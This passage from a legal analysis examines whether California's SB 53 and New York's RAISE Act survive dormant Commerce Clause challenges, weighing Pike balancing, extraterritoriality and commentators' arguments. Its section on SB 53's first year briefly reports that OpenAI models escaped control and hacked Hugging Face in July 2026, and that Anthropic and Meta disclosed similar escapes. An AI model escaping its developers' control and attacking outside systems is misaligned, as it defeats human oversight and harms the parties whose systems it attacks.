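Anthropic gave legislators a more persuasive explanation of how disclosure could help. Without a law, it wrote, companies building increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company bound by its published framework cannot do this quietly. This argument assumes that the companies' original promises were worth keeping. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because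 the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

California's legislators also had some evidence of danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also cited researchers who changed a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and obtained 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. The second example has little to do with SB 53, which would not cover such a specialised system. Neither example is evidence that publishing a framework reduces the danger, and the committee acknowledged that experts disagree about the size of the risk from rogue AI.

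Courts do not usually demand proof that a safety law works. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), which upheld an Indiana law on takeovers, the Supreme Court declined to second-guess legislators about whether a law would be useful. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), it allowed Maine to ban imported baitfish because of poorly understood risks to the state's own fish. The Court reasoned that Maine did not have to wait for irreversible damage, even though the ban openly discriminated against other states.

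A challenger would look instead to *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on most 65-foot double trailers. The ban was meant to improve safety, but after a 14-day trial the judge found the trailers as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa allowed. The ban also cost trucking companies about $12.6 million a year, and Iowa had weakened its case by making exceptions that favoured its own residents. A developer would need similarly strong evidence that safety frameworks achieve nothing, and SB 53 has produced little public evidence either way in its first year.

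### The first year of SB 53

The best-known test of SB 53 was the July 2026 escape of the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and according to Constantin, none of the incidents triggered the law.

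Legislators had made this result more likely in September 2025, when they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model is now reportable only if someone dies or is injured, or if the incident fits another category. Wiener has since said that choosing a narrower law was a mistake.

A challenger could argue that SB 53 missed the kind of event it was meant to reveal. Ziosi and colleagues instead conclude from the past year that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. This helps California show that the danger is real, but the benefit that counts under *Pike* is what the law does about it.

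SB 53 may be useful in the aftermath of the hack. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules in response, and if the rewrite materially changes the company's framework, SB 53 requires it to publish and explain the changes. Without the law, the public would have to rely on OpenAI to do so voluntarily.

The whistleblower rules may help less than the legislature hoped. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An employee outside the risk-management staff who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

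California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 so far. Some of the law's effects are also hidden, because the public cannot see incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly reports on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish similar reports on whistleblowers. New York's first report is due a year later. Until then, a court would have to judge the benefits mostly from legislative findings and news coverage, unless the state gave it confidential records.

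Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". A challenger would surely cite this as evidence that the law's benefits are small, but small benefits may still justify a small burden. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom responded to the escapes in September by ordering new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Mandatory standards could bring larger benefits than disclosure, but they would also impose larger burdens, and a court would have to weigh the two again.

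### Whether protection from a national catastrophe is a local benefit

*Pike* refers to "local" benefits, but an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on the power grid would harm people across the country. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, describes risks with consequences "for the state and beyond".

The most useful precedent is again *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* A majority of the Supreme Court accepted that Illinois could protect its own investors, but held that it had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. By that reasoning, California can count only SB 53's benefits to Californians, but it does not have to show that no one else benefits.

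Counting only the benefits to Californians changes the result a lot. Suppose ten large developers each spend the assumed $10 million a year, and treat the whole $100 million as the burden of SB 53. Suppose also that Californians would suffer 12% of the harm from a national catastrophe. If the catastrophe caused $1 billion in property damage, the statute's threshold, their share would be $120 million. SB 53 would have to prevent five such incidents every six years to break even.

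The result is very different for a pandemic that killed 100,000 Americans. At $13 million per life, close to the value that federal transport regulators use, the loss would be $1.3 trillion, and California's share about $156 billion. The law would then break even if it reduced the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about 1 in 1,600. Nobody knows whether it does, but *Pike* doesn't require a law to break even. The challenger would have to show that the burden was clearly excessive.

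Because their benefits reach other states, the laws are also less unfair to outsiders than the pork law was. Pork producers in Iowa had to pay for Californians' moral judgment. People in Iowa would pay slightly more for AI because of SB 53, but they would share in whatever protection it gives, though they had no vote on whether that protection was worth the price.

### a16z on the missing evidence

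Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap*, written for a16z five days after xAI sued Colorado, that judges "almost never have the data" to compare a state law's costs with its benefits. They note that in *Pike* the Court called Arizona's interest minimal without explaining how it had measured that interest. The Court also has not said what "clearly excessive" means in numbers. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, and they ask whether one that costs $3 or $4 would.

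They want every state AI bill to come with an estimate of its burdens, evidence of its benefits and an account of the less burdensome alternatives legislators rejected. States would review the results every six to twelve months. Companies could report their compliance costs voluntarily, including through an anonymous federal website, and attorneys general from other states could tell courts what a law costs their residents.

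Some of this would be easy to adopt. SB 53 already requires yearly reports on incidents, whistleblowers and the law's definitions, but not on compliance costs. The legislature could invite developers to report what they spent, and those figures might help either side in court.

Ramaswamy and Perault want the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs to analyse state laws that the administration thinks may burden interstate commerce excessively. The office has decades of experience with cost-benefit analysis, but it would be working for an administration that is campaigning against those laws, so a judge would have reason to seek another analysis as well.

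The argument also weakens a16z's earlier claims. In 2024, it called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous", and in 2025 it wrote that the costs of many state AI bills "far outweigh local benefits". It had no measurements of the laws' costs and benefits to support either claim. In court, the lack of evidence mostly helps the states, because the challenger has to prove its case under *Pike*.

Developers could supply much of the missing evidence. They know how many people work on their frameworks and whether they have delayed any release because of SB 53, and they could present their accounts in court, as the trucking company did in *Kassel*. But they would first have to allege enough of a burden to avoid dismissal. The pork producers and the business groups in the climate case both failed to do this.

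The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) doubts that courts will do much weighing. It sees *Ross* as part of a judicial retreat that leaves Congress and the executive branch to deal with state laws that impose costs elsewhere. This goes further than *Ross*, since six justices kept the *Pike* test available. But if trial judges continue to dismiss *Pike* claims at the first step, as Wright did, they will not consider better evidence about the benefits.

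## What law professors and commentators have argued

No court has ruled on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so much of the legal argument about them has taken place in essays, congressional testimony and think-tank papers. A large share of the case against the laws comes from Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law. Since August 2025, he has argued in a series of publications that states should not govern the development of frontier models. Writers who expect the laws to survive are more varied, but neither side discusses the statutes' wording in much detail.

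Most of these authors wrote before New York finished amending the RAISE Act in March 2026, so several of the arguments on both sides concern provisions that never took effect.

### A ban on legislating for other states

Frazier set out his basic argument in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an August 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review. He started from the principle that no state may project its laws into another, and argued that labs cannot train a separate model for each state because training takes months and is "not a modular process". He expected New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act to make labs change how they train, so he concluded that the two states would in effect be legislating for the whole country.

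He traces the principle to the Commerce Clause and three other parts of the Constitution. Justice Kavanaugh listed the same four clauses in his separate opinion in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which no other justice joined. The three additional clauses are a poor fit for a safety reporting law:

- The **Import-Export Clause** stops states from taxing imports and exports without Congress's consent. In *Woodruff v. Parham* (1869), the Supreme Court limited it to foreign trade.
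- The **Privileges and Immunities Clause** protects citizens of one state from discrimination in another. Under *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), corporations do not count as citizens for this purpose.
- The **Full Faith and Credit Clause** makes states respect each other's laws and court judgments. A developer in Austin would probably have to show that SB 53 overrode some law of Texas.

Frazier concedes that there is little consensus among scholars and courts on the source of the principle, but argues that courts can enforce a rule even if its origins are unclear. They can, but they must also know what the rule forbids. Frazier's argument depends on a broad version of the rule, close to the one against practical effects that the Court unanimously rejected in *Ross*. Even Arnold & Porter, advising an industry group, accepts that practical effects elsewhere are not enough on their own.

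Frazier also quotes Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, who said the act would protect everyone in "the city, state, country, and world". Frazier treats this as a tacit admission that New York meant to regulate beyond its borders. But a New York rule requiring schoolchildren to be vaccinated also protects people in New Jersey without regulating New Jersey.

The weakest part of the argument, at least against the current laws, is the prediction that labs would have to change their training. That prediction had some basis in the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, which Frazier was discussing, because its ban on dangerous releases could have made a developer retrain or withhold a model. Neither the amended act nor SB 53 contains such a ban. Even in July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that SB 53, the RAISE bill and a similar Michigan bill all required developers to publish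 safety protocols, and that state proposals had shifted from liability towards transparency.

### Pigs, trucks and training runs

On 18 September 2025, eleven days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Frazier testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he tried to distinguish AI from pork, writing that "a pig is a pig" but that a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from one trained to meet another's. He added in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that producers can afford to build new pig pens for California, whereas training a second frontier model is "a billion dollar undertaking".

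He is right that nobody will train 50 frontier models. A run that only just reaches SB 53's threshold costs $83 million, and 50 would cost more than $4 billion. But a developer can often change a model's behaviour after the main run by fine-tuning it, giving it different instructions or filtering its answers, so a state rule about behaviour might not require a second run.

The comparison with pork also does not help Frazier overcome *Ross*. Even Kavanaugh, who thought producers could hardly separate their pigs, rejected the rule against practical effects. The difficulty of separating products matters more under *Pike* balancing, where it can help show a substantial burden. A developer making that claim would need to identify a duty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act that forced it to train its models differently.

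Frazier also relies on the equality of the states. He notes that Virginia had about a fifth of the population when the Constitution was written, but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. This does not help his case much, because if the states are equal, California has as much power over sales in California as Delaware has over sales in Delaware, even though California's use of that power affects more companies.

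His most ambitious claim is that threats such as AI-assisted biological weapons place frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under federal authority. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about nuclear safety in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), but it relied on the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier AI.

Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI and leave its development to the federal government. He encourages states to require disclosures "in particular contexts". The report that a developer must publish when it deploys a model might fit that exception, but the safety framework is a harder case because much of it concerns development.

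In early 2026, Frazier returned to the subject with Adam Thierer in R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*. They argue that a small change in training can alter a model everywhere, just as replacing sugar with salt ruins a batch of cookies. They also cite *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways*, in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on long trailers. In their view, Iowa mistakenly treated each truck as a separate object rather than as part of a national network.

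Iowa lost after a trial showed that its ban did not improve safety, and no developer has produced comparable evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Frazier and Thierer also acknowledge that the enacted laws are more moderate than earlier versions, and that some state rules may not change the AI available elsewhere. A duty to publish a safety framework appears to be one of those rules, because it requires a developer to describe its precautions but not to change its model.

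Critics still object to New York and California setting national standards for labs outside their borders. As a constitutional argument, this objection again depends on the laws' practical effects. It is also weaker against California, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

They want Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, set standards for frontier models, which would not depend on the courts. Thierer had likewise asked Congress for a national framework in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. People who think the state laws are constitutional could also support federal standards. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment called model development the strongest case for federal regulation, but found that the chaos many people feared from conflicting state laws had not happened.

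### The obstruction doctrine

By July 2026, Frazier was looking for a way around *Ross*. Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposed that a state law should be unconstitutional if it does any of the following:

- closes off access to a national market
- fragments a subject that needs one national rule
- impedes a sustained federal effort.

He finds all three ideas in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that Washington's main purpose was to prevent competition, not to protect the road or its users. He added that only the federal government could judge whether interstate transport was adequate, and that the refusal defeated Congress's purpose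 in helping to pay for the highway.

*Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case, so a new doctrine based on it might be no stronger than the old one. Frazier replies that the Court in *Ross* only questioned whether judges can weigh a state's moral preferences against economic costs, and did not disturb the principles of market access and uniformity. But the Court also refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it changes how companies elsewhere do business.

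Applying the doctrine, he faults SB 1047 for making market access depend on compliance with rules that Congress had not authorised, but California's pork law did the same thing and survived a Commerce Clause challenge.

Frazier's argument against the RAISE Act relies on the need for a uniform rule. His main precedent is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), about a state law that limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. The law cost railways about $1 million a year because they had to break up longer trains around Arizona's borders or run short ones through neighbouring states as well. The Supreme Court struck it down even though Congress had considered regulating train length and had not done so. Frazier concludes that states may not step in when Congress is silent on a national subject.

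*Southern Pacific* supports Frazier better than *Buck* does because the Arizona law treated local and outside railways alike. However, the Court decided the case by weighing the burden on the railways against a safety benefit it found slight, and *Pike* later cited the decision as an example of balancing. Frazier is therefore still relying on the test he considers unreliable. In *Ross*, the Court also said that most of its decisions against genuinely neutral laws concerned transport, though Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues did not think the principle was limited to transport.

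Frazier's account of the RAISE Act also has problems. He writes that a developer cannot train models to satisfy New York, California and other states at the same time, but neither New York's law nor California's sets standards for training. He cites the June 2025 bill when describing the new office in the Department of Financial Services, but that office comes from the amended act.

Some of the older cases that Frazier discusses help New York. In *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915), the Court let Maryland make drivers from other states register their cars. New York's registration rule is closer to that requirement than to Washington's decision in *Buck* to keep a competitor off the road. In *Bradley v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1933), the Court let Ohio keep an interstate haulier off a congested highway. Brandeis, who wrote both *Buck* and *Bradley*, distinguished the earlier case because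 Ohio's purpose was safety. Frazier considers *Bradley* a mistake.

Frazier says that decades of investment can be enough to show a sustained federal effort, even if Congress has not passed a statute on the point. He does not explain how a court should identify such an effort on AI. A judge might have to choose between the president's order against state AI laws and the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on them.

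A court would have to adopt the obstruction doctrine before anyone could win a case with it. Frazier acknowledges that each part of the doctrine rests on a handful of cases and needs much more support, but he maintains that courts could already apply it.

### What if every state passed one?

In *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, Vanderbilt law student Thomas Farlow makes a simpler argument about uniformity. He concedes that the main state AI laws do not discriminate against outsiders, but fears that together they could bring AI development to a halt, which he says a court would "almost certainly" consider an excessive burden. He wrote in late 2025 about the original RAISE bill and a Tennessee law on AI imitations of people's voices, and does not discuss *Ross*.

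Under *Pike*, a court considers the burden of the law in front of it, so a developer could not normally defeat SB 53 by adding up the costs of every other state's AI laws. But Farlow finds support in a passage of *Healy v. Beer Institute*, where the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if many or all states adopted similar legislation.

If all 50 states copied SB 53, a developer could publish the same framework everywhere but might have to send summaries of its internal risks to 50 offices four times a year. Those 200 filings would be tedious but fairly cheap if the summaries were identical. If all 50 states instead copied the June 2025 RAISE bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, a single state could try to block the release of an open-weight model, and the most cautious judge in the country might decide whether anyone could have it. *Healy*'s question is therefore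 a much bigger problem for that bill than for the text that replaced it.

States have so far mostly copied each other. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the March 2026 amendment as bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California". The law firm Akerman reports that Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and does not tell them what their models should say. A later state could still pass a conflicting law, which would give a developer a stronger complaint, but the developer would normally have to direct it at the new law.

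### The argument that neutral safety laws are valid

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has made the most direct prediction that the frontier laws would survive. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) called the Commerce Clause argument against SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act, the laws named in Trump's draft order, "legally meritless". A month later, in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) softened this to "legally dubious" but kept the same prediction.

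Bullock reads *Ross* as generally requiring a challenger to show purposeful discrimination, which even the laws' critics do not usually allege. He also thinks the laws would pass the *Pike* test. Arizona's packing order in that case was meant to protect the reputation of its cantaloupe growers, and the Court noted that the case did not involve safety legislation, an area where it had long accepted local regulation. a16z claims the RAISE Act would do little for safety, but Bullock calls this a policy judgment that New York's legislature disagreed with. He doubts a federal court would substitute its own view.

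This is a good argument against a challenge based only on cost. It is even stronger for the amended RAISE Act than for the June 2025 text Bullock was defending, because the amendment reduced the burden. But he makes the law sound more settled than it is. He quotes a passage from Gorsuch's opinion to show that such choices belong to elected representatives, but only two other justices joined that passage, and six justices left room for challenges to neutral laws. The Court also struck down the limits on trains in *Southern Pacific* and trailers in *Kassel*, even though the states defended both as safety measures.

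His discussion of the Commerce Clause leaves out extraterritoriality. That omission matters most for SB 53, because a developer in Texas could object to California's control over its private use of a model even if compliance cost very little. Bullock does not say how a court should distinguish that situation from the takeovers in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*

He does say that an AI law would probably be unconstitutional if it burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones to give them an advantage. The RAISE Act's exemption for New York universities, adopted three months after his second commentary, is a much milder case, but it is the one part of the act to which his prediction may not apply.

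Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, told Axios in *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the administration's argument seemed to require laws that favour in-state companies. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, a commentary on a conservative news site, also doubted the strategy because state AI laws treat residents and outsiders alike. Both were discussing state AI laws in general. They are right that neutrality removes the easiest ground for a challenge, but a neutral law can still be challenged under *Pike*.

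### Laws for users in one state

The Harvard Law Review essay on Trump's executive order defends state laws against the reasoning in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, which rested on the premise that a website cannot keep out New Yorkers. The essay argues that this premise no longer holds because companies can often tell where a user is and offer different features in different states. For support, it cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages and observed how much the internet had changed.

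*Paxton* was a free speech case, so the essay has to extend *Paxton*'s reasoning to the Commerce Clause. A court could accept that extension without overturning any precedent, because the *Pike* test already depends on the size of the burden, and a company that can adjust its service for one state bears a smaller burden than one that has to change it for everyone.

However, the essay discusses AI services, while Frazier is mainly concerned with training. A developer can offer a service in California and withhold it in Nevada, but it cannot train the California part of a model separately. If a state required developers to remove dangerous knowledge from a model during training, knowing where users are would not help much. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this problem because they leave training decisions to the developer.

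The essay also states that existing AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. This is more plausible for the RAISE Act, which requires a model to have some connection to New York. SB 53 has no such requirement, so the claim is true of SB 53 only if a court reads a limit into the text.

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh take a similar view of internet regulation, though they do not discuss the frontier laws. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, they argue that the validity of a state's internet law should depend partly on whether a service can reliably identify users in that state. They read *Ross* as confirming that a state can regulate conduct that begins elsewhere, even if this imposes significant costs on people outside the state.

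In their version of the argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, they explain why such costs may be justified. They say courts should ask whether the costs to outsiders clearly exceed the benefits to people in the state. Applied to AI, this reasoning favours the state where the harm occurs. Texas, for example, gains jobs and tax revenue from a lab in Austin, so it may have too little reason to restrain a model that causes damage mostly in California.

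Goldsmith and Volokh's approach works best for a company that sells access to its model, because the company knows who its customers are. It is less useful for open-weight models, which developers cannot reliably keep out of one state. It also offers little guidance on models that a company uses only internally, since there are no customers to locate.

### Whether the Justice Department can sue

Bernard W. Bell, a law professor at Rutgers, asks who should be able to bring these cases. In *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a three-part series he wrote for the Yale Journal on Regulation shortly before Trump signed the final executive order, he argues that courts should refuse to hear many of the Commerce Clause suits described in the order. The series takes its title from the draft order, and Bell had in mind the draft's two examples, SB 53 and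 Colorado's AI Act.

Bell would let the Justice Department sue a state for discriminating against outsiders, but not bring a *Pike* claim or argue that neutral state laws are incompatible with one another. Those claims require weighing a state's interests against the value of a national market, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. In the second part of the Yale Journal on Regulation series, he adds that a judge would probably give more weight to a president's view of the national interest than to a company's complaint, which would tilt the balance against the states.

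Bell compares the strategy with President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, which the Supreme Court rejected in 1952. In an influential opinion in that case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. Bell thinks the Senate's vote against a moratorium on state AI laws is similar evidence of what Congress wants, although he admits that one chamber's vote counts for less than a statute.

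Bell would keep the Department out of court through the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain issues to the elected branches. The final part of the Yale Journal on Regulation series concedes that this would be an odd use of the doctrine, which ordinarily bars everyone from raising an issue. Bell would still let companies bring the same claims, so a court would have to accept a new version of the doctrine.

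Even if a court accepted Bell's theory, California and New York would gain only limited protection, because a developer covered by SB 53 could still make every argument that Bell would deny to the government. The Colorado case has not tested the theory, because xAI raised the Commerce Clause claims there and the Department relied on equal protection.

Bell is also more sympathetic than most defenders of state regulation to claims about inconsistent laws, and considers the internet a natural subject for such claims. He distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In the Illinois mudguard case, a truck could not use the same equipment in every state. In *Southern Pacific*, a railway could run short trains everywhere, but Arizona would then have decided the maximum length of trains in other states. Differences between SB 53 and the RAISE Act are of the *Southern Pacific* kind, but the stricter state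 usually decides only a minor matter, such as how quickly a company must report an incident.

### Where the authors disagree

The authors were often writing about different laws, and some need courts to change the doctrine before their arguments can succeed.

| Author | Laws in view | Would a court have to change the doctrine? |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier, 2025 | The June 2025 RAISE bill, Colorado's act and California proposals | Yes, because *Ross* rejected the rule against practical effects |
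| Frazier, 2026 | The amended RAISE Act and SB 1047 | Yes, by adopting a new test |
| Frazier and Thierer, for the R Street Institute | SB 53 and the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it | Probably, though Congress could act instead |
| Farlow | The June 2025 RAISE bill and a Tennessee law | Probably, to count the burdens of many laws together |
| Bullock | SB 53, Colorado's act and the June 2025 RAISE bill | No |
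| Harvard Law Review essay | State AI laws in general | No, but it extends a free speech ruling |
| Goldsmith and Volokh | State internet laws in general | No |
| Bell, in the Yale Journal on Regulation | SB 53 and Colorado's act | Yes, to bar some Justice Department suits |

Frazier and Bell both want Congress to make the main decisions about interstate commerce, but they disagree about what should happen while Congress does nothing. Frazier would have courts strike down obstructive state laws even if this left no rule in place. Bell would leave neutral state laws in force unless Congress removed them or a private challenger won in court. *Ross* gives Bell's view more support, because Gorsuch noted that pork producers had been asking Congress for relief since 2015, and the Court still declined to provide it.

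The most important disagreement is whether training a model in one state is conduct "wholly outside" another state where people use it. Frazier argues that training is a national activity that no single state may direct. Goldsmith and Volokh's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because conduct that begins in Texas can have consequences in California that California may regulate.

A state's authority comes from the sale or injury within its borders, and courts can then examine what happened earlier in another state. California could refuse to allow the sale of pork because of how a farmer in Iowa raised the pigs. Similarly, under product liability law, if a car designed in Michigan injures someone in Montana, a Montana jury may decide that the design was defective. The same reasoning could apply to a training run in Texas, even though the run may well be physically wholly outside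 California.

California should therefore be able to require a developer that sells a model to Californians to explain how it assessed the model's risks, wherever the training took place. Frazier's argument is much stronger when no sale or injury has occurred. Suppose the Austin developer starts a training run that would pass 10^26 operations, then abandons it after a month without letting anyone use the model. The company would already be a frontier developer under SB 53's definitions. The RAISE Act would not cover the abandoned model unless some of the work had taken place in New York.
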